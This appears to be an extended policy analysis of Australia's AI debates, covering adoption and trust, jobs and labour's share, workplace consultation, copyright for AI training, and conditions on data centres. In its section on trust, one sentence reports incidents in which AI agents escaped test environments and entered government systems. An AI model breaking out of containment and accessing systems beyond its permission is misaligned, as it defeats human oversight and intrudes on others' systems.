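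The greater risk is that rules discourage firms from using AI at all. The Commission calculates that each ten-percentage-point fall in adoption would cost about A$17 billion a year, more than eight times what large firms spend on privacy compliance. A rule that raised adoption by ten points, by persuading more firms and customers to use AI, would add the same amount. The economic case for or against regulation therefore depends largely on whether it would raise or lower adoption.

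### Whether trust raises adoption

Supporters of regulation say it would raise adoption, because people avoid technology they do not trust. The industry department made this argument in 2023, and the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee repeated it in November 2026. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that Britain must spread AI throughout its economy to get the full benefit, and that this will not happen if people do not trust it. The committee thought trust had already suffered from incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and entered government systems.

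The Commission did not dispute this in principle. It wrote that consistent and reliable regulation could promote trust, which makes businesses more willing to invest in and adopt AI.

Surveys show that Australians are wary of AI but use it anyway. In a poll of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries that Ipsos ran for Google, 49 per cent of Australians had used AI in the past year, compared with an average of 48 per cent. Stanford University's 2025 AI index ranked Australia among the countries least optimistic about AI. The payroll company ADP found that 44 per cent of Australian workers used AI several times a week, but only 13 per cent expected it to improve their job responsibilities over the coming year, Dynamic Business reported in November 2026.

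Distrust has evidently not stopped individuals from using chatbots. Businesses have been slower, but they usually cite a lack of time, money or legal certainty, and the Commission suspected that Australia's generally low business investment also contributed. Trust probably matters more where an organisation needs other people's cooperation. A hospital that wants to record consultations with an AI scribe needs patients to agree, and an employer gets little from a tool that its staff avoid.

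None of these surveys can show whether a law would change people's minds. To find out, researchers would have to compare trust and adoption before and after a law took effect, and the general AI laws abroad are too recent or too incomplete for that. So the argument that regulation would increase adoption is plausible but untested, as is the argument that it would reduce adoption.

### What could happen to jobs

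The Commission's A$116 billion estimate assumes that employment and working hours stay at their present levels, so anyone who loses a job to AI finds another with similar hours. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government body that advises on the country's future workforce, tested how likely that is. Its study, *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

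Jobs and Skills Australia measured how exposed each occupation is to automation, in which AI does a task instead of the worker, and separately to augmentation, in which AI helps the worker do it. It then used an economic model to trace the effects through wages, prices and demand in other industries. It found that AI was more likely to augment tasks than to automate them in most occupations. But employment in the model was lower at first than it would have been without AI, and higher only later. The agency's technical papers call these scenarios "illustrative", so they are not forecasts of how many people will lose their jobs or when.

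Augmentation can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose a call centre employs ten people, and an AI assistant lets each of them handle a quarter more calls. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs only eight people. If the savings lower its prices and bring in new customers, it may keep all ten or hire more. Jobs and Skills Australia noted that workers might keep the time AI saves as a lighter workload, or employers might use it for other tasks, lower costs or better service. Its exposure measures can show that the call centre's work will change, but not how the owner will respond.

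Most forecasts show a small net gain in jobs. EY expects a gain of 36,000 to 44,000 by 2036, about 0.3 per cent of a workforce of more than 14 million. Construction, wholesale and retail would gain the most, and agriculture and mining would lose a few. A World Economic Forum report that the Commission cited projects that AI and related technology will create 11 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 9 million. Clerical and administrative work would lose the largest proportion. Treasury warned in its September brief of a risk to increasingly high-skilled jobs. A net gain can still leave some workers worse off, since a bookkeeper who loses a job in Adelaide cannot easily take a construction job in Perth.

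Evidence from 2026 does not yet show the early losses in the model. Results released in the first half of the year suggested that young university graduates had good employment outcomes, although many people had expected them to be among the first to suffer. The government is developing a way to track how the labour market has changed since the launch of ChatGPT, with a focus on entry-level jobs.

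Good average results can hide losses in particular occupations, and redundancy counts miss firms that stop hiring. The graduate results therefore give reason to doubt that AI has already caused large-scale damage, but they are a weak basis for predicting the next few years, especially since AI can now do much longer tasks than when Jobs and Skills Australia did its study.

### Who would get the money

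The Productivity Commission's formula assumes that labour's share of output stays at 53 per cent, so wages would rise in line with productivity and workers would get about half of the A$116 billion. But in step 4, half of all uses of AI save only labour, and automation of that kind tends to shift income from wages to profits. If that happened, the economy could grow by the full amount and workers could still get much less than half of the gain.

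Antic also worried that a large share of the profits would go to foreign technology companies. At the prices the Commission quoted, foreign suppliers would take only a modest share, since a A$40 subscription costs much less than the value of the extra output it helps a worker produce. But Australian firms that reorganise their work around one supplier's model may find it hard to switch if the price goes up.

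The National AI Plan promises to spread the benefits of AI, but it offers workers mainly training and better public services, and gives them no new rights at work. The Australian Bureau of Statistics already publishes the split between wages and profits, which would show if labour's share fell, but not how much of the fall AI had caused.

### What committees wanted for workers

Three parliamentary committees have asked for more than training. The Senate's AI committee made three recommendations about work (numbers 5 to 7) in November 2024. One was to widen the definition of high-risk AI, which became irrelevant when the government dropped the guardrails. The others were to make work health and safety law cover risks from AI, and to consult workers, employers and their organisations on whether further rules were needed. The government did not respond separately to the safety recommendation.

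The House of Representatives' employment committee looked at the subject in more detail. It began an inquiry in April 2024 into AI and automated decisions at work, and reported in February 2025 with 21 recommendations. In a release that Medianet (2025) carried, the committee described employers' use of surveillance technology and data collection as "very concerning and excessive". Its report, *The Future of Work*, called for the government to:

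- treat AI as high-risk when employers use it for decisions about staff
- ban AI from making final decisions on matters such as hiring and firing without human oversight
- write a code of practice with Safe Work Australia, the national safety body, that would limit uses of AI that harm workers' mental health
- strengthen workers' privacy and their right to be consulted.

Information Age's *Using AI to hire workers is high risk* describes the ban and the code, and reports the committee's warning that biased training data was leading software to shut out women and other groups. Unions welcomed the report. Business groups said some of the changes would increase "union power by stifling innovation", according to InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules*.

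The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) gave the government's response. It agreed that AI allows employers to automate the work of managers as well as of the people they manage. It used "employees" broadly, to include gig workers and job applicants where relevant, but referred readers to existing legislation for what the law requires in each case. Ministers still listed AI safety at work among their priorities in July 2026, more than a year after the committee reported.

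### When employers have to consult staff

Australian employers already have a duty to consult staff about major changes that are likely to affect them significantly. The Fair Work Act 2009 requires every enterprise agreement (a collective agreement between an employer and its staff) to include this duty, and industry awards, which set minimum pay and conditions, contain similar clauses. Unions told the Productivity Commission that these rules do not work well for AI, while employer groups said that they do.

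The main weakness of the standard clause is that it takes effect only once an employer has made a definite decision to introduce a major change. A supermarket chain can choose a rostering program and sign the contract before it talks to its staff. The staff can then influence how the chain introduces the program but have little say in whether it does. Earlier discussion can help employers too. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank reversed a decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, and admitted that it still needed the roles.

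*AI For All of Us* (John Curtin Research Centre, 2026), a report with a foreword by the head of the shop workers' union, proposes requiring employers to consult workers and unions before they introduce AI. It also proposes mandatory human oversight and a panel of AI experts to advise the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, on disputes. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, told the joint committee in November that existing rules did not protect staff from job losses, intrusive monitoring, or employers who use their work to train AI without proper consent. She asked for a regulator with enforcement powers.

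The joint committee gave the unions only part of what they wanted. Witnesses told it that staff often feel management has imposed AI on them, and it recommended that the government encourage earlier and genuine consultation before AI tools go live. That would leave the Fair Work Act unchanged, so the supermarket chain could still sign the contract before consulting staff. Parliament could require earlier consultation with a small amendment, because the duty to consult already exists and only its starting point would move. Employers would face some delay and the risk of more disputes, but nobody in the debate has measured how long the delay would be, or whether staff who have a say use the tools more.

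### Small firms

The joint committee also found that small and medium-sized firms wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity, according to Dynamic Business. In Recommendation 44, the committee asks the government to work with unions and industry so that AI raises productivity for both organisations and workers, especially in smaller firms. It also recommends programs and awareness campaigns to show businesses how they might benefit. These proposals bear on the A$116 billion estimate because small firms are furthest from the 70 per cent adoption that the Productivity Commission assumed.

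An assistant minister had already given a speech on "AI for the underdog" on 6 May 2026 (Treasury, 2026). He said the real test of AI was whether it helped a small business owner with work such as quoting and rostering.

A lack of time may hold firms back more than a lack of awareness of AI. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, Angad Soin of the accounting software company Xero said that Australia's 2.7 million small businesses did not have time to test new tools and train staff. He suggested that the government share the cost of approved AI tools through vouchers, which would also help Xero, as it sells software to these firms. A survey by another software company, Asana, found that 94 per cent of Australian organisations were experimenting with AI but only 22 per cent had reached advanced use with measurable improvements. If that is roughly right, a subsidy that only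 gets more firms to try AI would do little for productivity. Most of the gain would have to come from helping firms change how they work, which takes longer and costs more than buying a subscription.

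## Whether AI companies must pay for the works they train on

Developers train AI models on books, songs, photographs and news stories, most of which are under copyright. A company that copies these works in Australia to train a model generally needs the copyright owners' permission. However, Australian copyright law does not apply to copying done overseas, where companies train the best-known models. An Australian novelist may therefore have no claim in Australia when an American company trains a model on her book overseas.

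In October 2025 the government ruled out a copyright exception that would have let companies train AI in Australia without the copyright owners' permission. Less than a year later it was privately consulting on two schemes that would let companies train on a work unless its owner had taken steps to stop them.

### Why training can infringe copyright

Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so nobody infringes by learning from a crime novel how to build a plot. But training an AI model usually involves copying. The company downloads a work, stores it in a dataset with millions of others, and feeds it to the model in pieces, which creates more copies in the computers' memory. The Copyright Act 1968 gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a substantial part of a work, and a digital copy counts as a reproduction. The company can therefore infringe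 even if the finished model never repeats a sentence from the work.

Australia's exceptions to copyright are narrow. "Fair dealing" covers listed purposes such as research or study, criticism, parody and news reporting, and training a commercial model does not fit easily into any of them. Another exception, for temporary copies made while using technology, might cover copies in memory but probably not a stored dataset. The United States has a broader exception, fair use, which lets a court excuse any kind of copying it considers fair. The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended fair use in a report tabled in 2014, and the Productivity Commission did so in 2016, but no government adopted it. No Australian court has decided whether training a model infringes copyright.

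Where the copying happens matters more than any of the exceptions. A copyright owner can sue under the Act only over something a person does, or authorises, in Australia. If a company in Oregon scrapes a Melbourne newspaper's website, it makes the copies there, and the newspaper has to rely on American law, which can be a poor substitute. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 a book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so it left out Australian authors who had never registered there.

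A foreign company could still infringe copyright if it stored copies of works on servers in Australia, or if its chatbot gave Australian users a substantial part of a work. Otherwise, the present law mainly affects where companies train and has done little to keep Australian works out of their models.

### The advice from 2024 to early 2026

The Senate committee made three recommendations on copyright in November 2024. Recommendation 8 was that the government keep consulting creative workers about "the unprecedented theft of their work" through the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a forum run by the Attorney-General's Department. Recommendation 9 was that it require developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, and to license and pay for them. Recommendation 10 was that it urgently consult on how to pay creators for commercial AI outputs based on their work.

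Recommendations 9 and 10 could have applied to models trained overseas if Parliament had made disclosure or payment a condition of selling AI products in Australia, though the committee did not say this explicitly. The Copyright Agency (2024), which collects licence fees for authors and publishers, called the recommendations essential.

The copyright advisory group for schools and technical colleges had given the committee the opposite advice, arguing that the lack of a fair use exception made it significantly harder to develop and use AI in Australia. In reply, the Copyright Agency pointed to the wide range of content that developers could already license, and to more than 24 American lawsuits then under way. Its page *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) reproduces both arguments.

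In August 2025 the Productivity Commission reopened the question in its interim report. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* sets out the Commission's three options: leave the law alone; make licensing easier, for instance through collecting societies (bodies that license many owners' works together); or amend the Copyright Act to add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large numbers of works. Under the exception, owners could still have argued that a particular use was unfair. The Commission only asked for views on the exception, but creative organisations reacted as if it had recommended it.

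On 26 October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she described it as a proposal to let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". Her definition left room for other changes, such as a scheme in which companies pay something but do not need permission. Ministers can distinguish that scheme from the exception they rejected because companies would have to pay.

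The reference group met over the following two days to discuss a paid licensing framework, cheaper ways to enforce copyright, and the status of material made with AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025). The consultation covered voluntary licensing, a compulsory (statutory) licence, and extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society's deals also apply to non-members.

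The Productivity Commission's final report, in December, advised the government to change nothing yet and to spend three years monitoring whether licensing markets developed, what happened to creators' incomes and how foreign courts ruled. If the problems remained, the government should then hold an independent review. This was a sensible response to uncertain evidence, but Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) noted that although businesses would have stable rules in the short term, they would face significant uncertainty about what those rules mean until courts decide some cases.

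In its April 2026 response to the Senate committee, the government said it was still considering what the reference group had told it. It did not promise the disclosure of training data that Recommendation 9 called for, although the Attorney-General's Department had presented feedback on transparency to the group more than a year earlier.

### What the government is consulting on

In his July 2026 speech on AI, Albanese said no company should use Australian work to build or train AI "without the artist's control", including control of the work's price, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026).

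On 15 September David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents in the Senate, titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the two options in them:

- **A quota of deals.** Once a company had made financial deals with enough rights holders, it could train on any other Australian material that the owner had not protected.
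- **Deals that cover non-members.** Companies would sign deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which could also grant access to works by people in the same industry who had never joined.

Under both options, people who did not want a company to train on their work would have to "digitally protect" it. The documents listed compensation and control among their principles, along with certainty for AI companies. Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Labor replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

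Later accounts come mostly from opponents. In October the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders wrote to Albanese about a reported "safe harbor" that would protect companies from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals. In November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) listed the options as statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas, and noted that nobody had seen any legislative text. The Australian Financial Review then reported that ministers were considering exempting music.

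The government has therefore not chosen a scheme or introduced a bill. The leaked documents are good evidence that in September it was considering two options, both of which would have reversed the present default.

### Payment without permission

The options are easier to compare if payment and permission are considered separately. The table shows how each option would affect a hypothetical novelist in Hobart who publishes her own books and belongs to no collecting society.

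| Arrangement | Can she refuse? | What she would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Present law, training in Australia | Yes, and the company has to ask | Whatever she negotiates |
| Present law, training overseas | Not under Australian law | Nothing under Australian law |
| Quota of deals | Only by protecting her books | Probably nothing, unless the scheme includes a fund |
| Deals that cover non-members | Only by protecting her books | Possibly a share, if the society can find her |
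| Statutory licence | No | A fee that the parties agree or a tribunal sets |
| Voluntary collective licence | Yes, by not joining | A share, if she joins |

Australia already has a statutory licence that lets teachers copy material from any source without checking who owns it, while schools pay for the use. The Copyright Agency (2026) praises the scheme for saving everyone time. But unlike teachers' copying, AI training can lead to works that compete with the originals. A statutory licence for AI training would guarantee payment but remove rights holders' ability to refuse. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, pointed out that this contradicts the government's stated commitment to rights holders' control.

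A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away, but a program can ignore it. A novelist's request on her own site also would not cover a pirated copy on somebody else's. A central register of people who refuse to have their work used would cover pirated copies if companies had to check every work against it, but she would still have to know that the register existed.

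### Recommendation 31

Recommendation 31 of the joint committee's final report of 24 November 2026 asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*). Related recommendations call for transparency about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses. The committee did not say how the payments would work, and its report is vague about permission.

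Ministers could cite the recommendation to support almost any paid scheme, including either of the leaked options. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, instead welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026). Both readings are fair, because the committee wanted both to strengthen copyright and to keep Australia attractive to AI investors.

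The recommendation's literal wording also leaves two gaps. It refers to language models, so it may not cover image and music generators. It also covers only training done in Australia, and companies mostly train in other countries. Penalties that apply only in Australia would give them another reason to stay away, unless training there legally was cheap and simple.

The Coalition and Labor agreed on the general direction, and Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported this as support for a new way to pay artists. Their agreement does not commit the Coalition to the opt-out that Cash had attacked two months earlier. But together the two parties have more than enough Senate votes to change the law, so Labor may not need the Greens or Pocock.

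### The case for changing the law

AI companies' best argument is that large models train on text from billions of web pages, and that nobody can identify most of the owners, let alone negotiate with them. The sum owed to each owner would often be smaller than the cost of finding them. Licences work for a record label or a newspaper group, but only some kind of rule covering owners who have not signed one can make it lawful to copy the rest of the web.

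Supporters can add that current law gives Australian creators very little money. A company that trains in the United States pays them nothing under Australian law, so a modest payment from one that trains in Australia could leave them better off. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported in July that AI companies had offered to pay into a fund for creatives. Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing.

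The companies have also tied the issue to data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, wrote that they were offering billions of dollars of investment in return for a copyright change, and that Labor was split. OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly told The Australian that the company was not ready to discuss local training while copyright was an obstacle.

The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* sets out a detailed alternative from Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group. A company would buy a permit to train AI in Australia without copyright restrictions. Australian rights holders could opt out, and a separate fund would support creators.

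The permit fee would go into general government revenue, however, so creators would depend on future budgets to keep the fund going. An opt-out only for Australians could also breach the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which generally requires countries to treat foreign authors at least as well as their own.

Not all of the technology industry wants new rules. In its submission to the reference group, the AIIA (2025) supported voluntary licensing and opposed statutory and extended collective licences, arguing that these could disrupt licensing markets and deter investment. The Digital Creators Coalition made much the same argument a year later on behalf of creators.

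### Why the music industry and Pocock object

The music industry says a market for its works already exists. Songwriters and record companies license their work every day to broadcasters, streaming services and filmmakers. APRA AMCOS told the joint committee that not one major AI platform had asked for a licence in Australia in four years. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, told the companies, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." Licences are therefore on offer, but this doesn't explain why nobody has bought one. The most likely reason is that companies training overseas don't need an Australian licence, which is part of the developers' argument.

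APRA AMCOS's opposition to the option that covers non-members carries some weight, because a collecting society would license more works and handle more money under it. The objection is about bargaining power. At present, a company that wants to train on a catalogue in Australia has to reach a deal or go without. If it could use the catalogue by default, the owner could only threaten to withdraw it, and the price would probably fall. *'Doomsday' warning* (Mulcrone, 2026) reports that Annabelle Herd, who heads the record companies' association ARIA, warned that the change would let companies use music without consulting individual artists.

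Exempting music from the change would address most of these concerns, but the music industry rejected the idea. According to The Point's *'A tax haven for cultural content'* (2026), Pocock called it a "divide and conquer strategy". The music industry is well organised and its work is relatively easy to license, so an exemption would protect the people best able to protect themselves. Illustrators and freelance writers would be left with the opt-out and lose the music industry as their strongest ally.

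Other creators object to AI companies training on their work even if they are paid, so for them a right to payment cannot replace a right to refuse. A children's author, for example, may not want a machine to write in her style. Some Indigenous communities have protocols about who may use particular stories and designs, and a fee cannot make up for ignoring them.

Paul Dempsey, the singer of Something for Kate, learned that companies in the US had already scraped his band's entire catalogue. He told the Australia Institute's podcast, *Follow the Money*, that weaker laws would make Australia "a kind of laundering haven" for works from around the world. This is plausible because Australian copyright law governs copying in Australia whoever wrote the work, so a change would affect foreign authors too. The Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) asked American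 writers to sign a statement against it for this reason. A company could train on their books in Australia and sell the model elsewhere. It is unsettled whether the model itself would infringe copyright where it was sold, though an English court has ruled for an AI company on a similar question.

Pocock, who wrote a 69-page dissent from the joint committee's report, shares this worry. He said Australia "must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands". *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, summarises his copyright proposals. He wants the government to leave the law as it is, enforce it and help AI companies and rights holders reach licensing deals. He wants the law changed only after full public consultation, with economic modelling and the consent of most rights holders.

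The demands for consultation and modelling are reasonable, since ministers had circulated their options privately and have published no estimate of what creators would gain or lose. The consent condition looks unworkable because anyone who has taken a photograph owns copyright, and it would be impossible to ask them all. Enforcement would also do little about training overseas, so Pocock's plan would preserve the right to refuse without bringing in much money.

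Most Australians seem to support the rule that AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted works. In a poll of 1,524 adults released by ARIA, 78 per cent supported keeping the rule and 9 per cent favoured removing it (Laguilles 2026, *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*). The question was about dropping the need for permission, and people might answer differently if asked about a scheme that paid artists and let them opt out.

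### A possible class action

Four days before the joint committee reported, Shine Lawyers began investigating what was described as Australia's first class action over AI and copyright. The firm is considering claims against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic, but has not filed any. Bansal notes a tension with the committee's approach, because a payment scheme would let training go ahead for a price, while the claimants would argue that it should never have happened without consent.

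The main difficulty for copyright owners who sue will be showing that the copying happened in Australia, because only the companies know what they copied and where. A duty to disclose training data would help, and so would a cheaper way to sue. The government has been considering a small claims forum for copyright, although Mallesons' *Creators first* presents this as a recurring idea in Australian reform. The forum would suit a photographer's claim over one picture used without permission better than a claim against Google.

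### How other countries handle it

The leaked options most closely resemble the European Union's rule, except that they add payment. Under a 2019 directive, companies in the EU can copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining without paying, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations and publish a summary of their training data. According to the Act's preamble, the duty to respect reservations applies wherever the training takes place, so a company that trained a model in Australia would still have to comply if it sold the model in the EU.

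The News/Media Alliance argues that opt-outs from the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining have failed. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics, which the exception did not allow.

Japan went further in 2018. Its law permits copying for data analysis, including by businesses, if the aim is not to enjoy the work and the copying would not unreasonably harm the owner. Owners have no general right to opt out or be paid. The Copyright Agency told the Senate committee in 2024 that Japan was considering scaling back this exception. Japanese officials issued guidance that year on its limits. For example, training a model to reproduce a particular artist's expression may fall outside the exception.

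**Singapore** has allowed copying for computer analysis, including for commercial purposes, since 2021. A company must have lawful access to the work, but the copyright owner cannot use a contract to forbid the analysis. A publisher can keep its articles behind a paywall, but cannot sell a company a subscription on the condition that it not train on them. Neither country's law would give the Hobart novelist payment or satisfy Albanese's promise of control.

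In the United States the answer depends on fair use, and judges have disagreed about how it applies. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not, which led Anthropic to settle. Days later another judge ruled for Meta, but only because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. A third judge had earlier ruled against a company that copied a legal publisher's notes to build a competing research tool. All three were trial-court rulings, so neither the Australian schools' view that American law allows training nor the publishers' view that it requires negotiation is settled law.

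Britain has had much the same debate as Australia. Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* lists the options in the British government's consultation, which included doing nothing and requiring a licence in every case. Ministers originally preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out. They dropped that preference in March 2026 after protests from musicians and authors, and British law still allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In the Getty Images case of November 2025, the High Court in London held that a model that stores no copies of the pictures it was trained on is not itself an infringing copy. If other courts agree, a company could train a model in a country with looser copyright law and then sell it in one with stricter law.

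British publishers and authors have started a collective licence for generative AI, which covers only publishers that opt in, according to the Copyright Agency (2026). The agency's licence for Australian businesses has let their staff put news articles into AI prompts since May 2025, and in 2026 the agency consulted its members on further AI licences. These schemes pay owners and let them refuse, without a change in the law, but a company can train overseas without buying a licence.

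## On what terms Australia should host data centres and build its own AI

Companies that want to train AI models in Australia also need data centres, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run software. The largest new ones are built mainly to train AI models or run them to answer users' questions. Foreign companies are offering to pay for them. Australia would supply the land, electricity and water, and would come to depend more on firms subject to another country's laws. None of the main reports opposes data centres, but they differ on what Australia should ask for in return and how much AI it should build itself.

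### What data centres bring and what they use

Companies invested US$6.7 billion in Australian data centres in 2024, the second-highest figure in the world, according to the Australian Government. The country has more than 250 data centres, which use about 2 per cent of its grid electricity, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Can Australia's grid keep pace with the data centre boom*.

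That share is expected to grow. In 2025 the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the eastern grid, forecast that data centres there would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, three times their use at the time and about 6 per cent of the total. Mandala, a consultancy working for data centre operators, estimated in 2024 that capacity would rise from 1,350 megawatts to 3,100 by 2030. If all of that capacity ran at full power all year, it would use 27 terawatt-hours, more than twice the grid operator's forecast.

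The gap arises partly because companies fill new buildings gradually and seldom run them at full capacity. Planned capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity data centres will use, but a better guide to the power lines they need, because the grid has to meet their peak demand. Both forecasts predate the government's push for frontier training, so they may be too low.

Where data centres are built matters more for water than how much they use nationally. The Australian Government says conventional cooling can use tens of millions of litres a year. Twenty million litres is about what 100 Sydney households use, a small amount for a city, but new sites can be many times larger and are built near each other. Reuters reported in 2025 that Sydney Water, the city's public utility, expected data centres to need up to a quarter of its drinking water by 2035. Closed-loop cooling, which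 recirculates the same water, would reduce this but often uses more electricity.

In May 2026 the Senate ordered a separate inquiry into these effects, with a report due on 16 November (Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026)). Climateworks Centre's *Submission to the artificial intelligence and data centres inquiry and report consultation* warns that the industry's growth will strain the electricity, land and water that Australia needs to reach net zero emissions. It recommends managing the expansion rather than stopping it.

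### From voluntary principles to proposed conditions

The 2024 Senate committee heard that AI had "significant" effects on energy use, emissions, water and land, according to w.media's *Australian Government's review into AI focuses on data centre sustainability* (2024). In Recommendation 13, the committee asked the government to coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure so that it was sustainable, delivered value for Australians and served the national interest, but the committee did not set limits or propose a charge.

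A year later, in the National AI Plan, ministers treated data centres as national infrastructure. According to Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan*, they promised to coordinate federal and state approvals and to write principles covering efficient cooling and new renewable power. The government published its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* on 23 March 2026. Operators should also train apprentices and work with unions and educators on skills shortages, according to the government's *Australia’s expectations for data centres*. Webb and colleagues point out that the expectations were non-binding guidance.

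Nine days later the government tabled its response to Recommendation 13. It described voluntary principles that it was still developing with the states, and said it was exploring coordinated approvals for projects that met them. Ministerial councils were looking at the effects on the grid and on water. The government also praised operators who were already signing long-term contracts with wind and solar farms. The praise is reasonable, but rules are mainly needed for operators who don't do this voluntarily.

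The Strategist saw some merit in vague expectations, because a company that doesn't know how many apprenticeships are enough may offer more than a fixed minimum would have required. However, the federal government has only a limited role in assessing these projects, mainly through foreign investment review and the national electricity rules. The states do much of the approving, and a state that wants the construction jobs can accept less.

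Albanese's AI Standards, announced in July, are supposed to be firmer. CEDA's *The Office of AI and the shape of Australia data centre future* says the government expects large AI data centres to contribute at least as much energy to the grid as they consume. In September his department, PM&C, asked for comments on a fuller set of requirements in *Getting it right* (2026). A binding version would have to settle several details.

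| Proposed requirement for large data centres | What a binding rule would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Contribute to the energy transition | Whether new supply must match use over a year or hour by hour |
| Minimise water use | Whether recycled water counts, and how much extra electricity is acceptable |
| Impose no net costs on consumers and communities | Who pays for a new power line if the data centre closes early |
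| Engage with local communities and councils | Whether consultation comes before the company chooses a site |
| Build skills | How many training places a project of a given size must offer |

The first detail could matter most. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, which a solar farm of about 400 megawatts could match. But the solar farm produces nothing at nine in the evening, when the data centre still needs its 100 megawatts. The company would meet an annual target while still competing with its neighbours for evening power, which is often the most expensive. An hourly rule would prevent this, but it would require batteries or other supply.

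Companies that train AI models would face further conditions. PM&C wants them to contribute to Australia's security and safety, invest in local skills and research, and support creative workers. The government is considering creative workers' copyright separately.

The joint committee endorsed most of this approach in November. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that it supported both data centres and frontier training in Australia. It called for national standards on energy, water and local effects, conditions on the companies that train advanced models, and computing capacity reserved for domestic use. The reserved capacity is the most concrete of these, because it would give Australian researchers and firms something they could use. The recommendations otherwise closely follow the government's September paper. The Queenslander's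 *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that a senator complained in October that the government had vetted one of the committee's letters.

### Pocock's dissent

David Pocock's dissent from the joint committee's report accuses Labor and the Coalition of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He had called for a levy a month before the committee reported, as The Point's *'Imagine siding with the tech bros'* records. The Communist Party of Australia's newspaper lists his demands on data centres:

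- a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue
- a pause on all approvals until strict rules are in place
- a ban on gas as a primary power source
- as little diesel backup as possible, and no fuel tax credit for it (a refund of the tax that businesses pay on some fuel)
- additional renewable energy, under rules that companies cannot game
- genuine consultation, with a continuing role for local councils.

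He also wants transitional arrangements so that the rules reach data centres already operating or under construction.

Pocock argues that investment brings a "sugar hit" and the downsides come later. He says the building boom is already adding to inflation and interest rates and taking builders away from housing, and could later affect power, gas and diesel prices, emissions and drinking water. The claim about builders is plausible, because data centres and apartment blocks need the same electricians. The effect on power bills is more a forecast than a present fact, because data centres still use little of the grid's electricity. He also warns against repeating past mistakes, and he has long argued that Australia collects too little from its gas exports.

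A levy on revenue would be harder to avoid than a tax on profit, which a multinational can reduce by paying fees to its foreign affiliates. A data centre that earned A$200 million a year would owe A$10 million even if it made a loss. But a company that trains its own model in its own data centre sells nothing there, so it might have little revenue to tax. An operator that rents space to Australian banks would pay the full levy and probably pass some of it on to them. To tax the companies Pocock has in mind, Parliament would have to value the computing they do for themselves.

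The rule on additional renewable energy is his best proposal. Without it, a company could buy the output of a solar farm that was going to open anyway and call itself green, while everyone else used more coal and gas. The effect of the gas ban is less certain. It would stop companies from building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but a data centre that used the grid instead might cause other gas plants to run longer.

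Labor and Coalition members chose to support the investment and attach conditions to it. PM&C had made the main argument against delay in September, when it wrote that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment" because security, productivity and science depend on it. According to Dynamic Business, the committee wanted Australia neither to follow the larger AI powers nor to sit on the sidelines. Earlier in November, a New South Wales committee dropped two proposals for a moratorium. EconoTimes' *NSW Panel Urges Water-Cost Reform, Drops Two Moratorium Proposals* (2026) reports that the state committee instead wanted developers to pay efficient water costs, and that it also sought closer checks on the combined effects of projects and a public register of their power and water needs.

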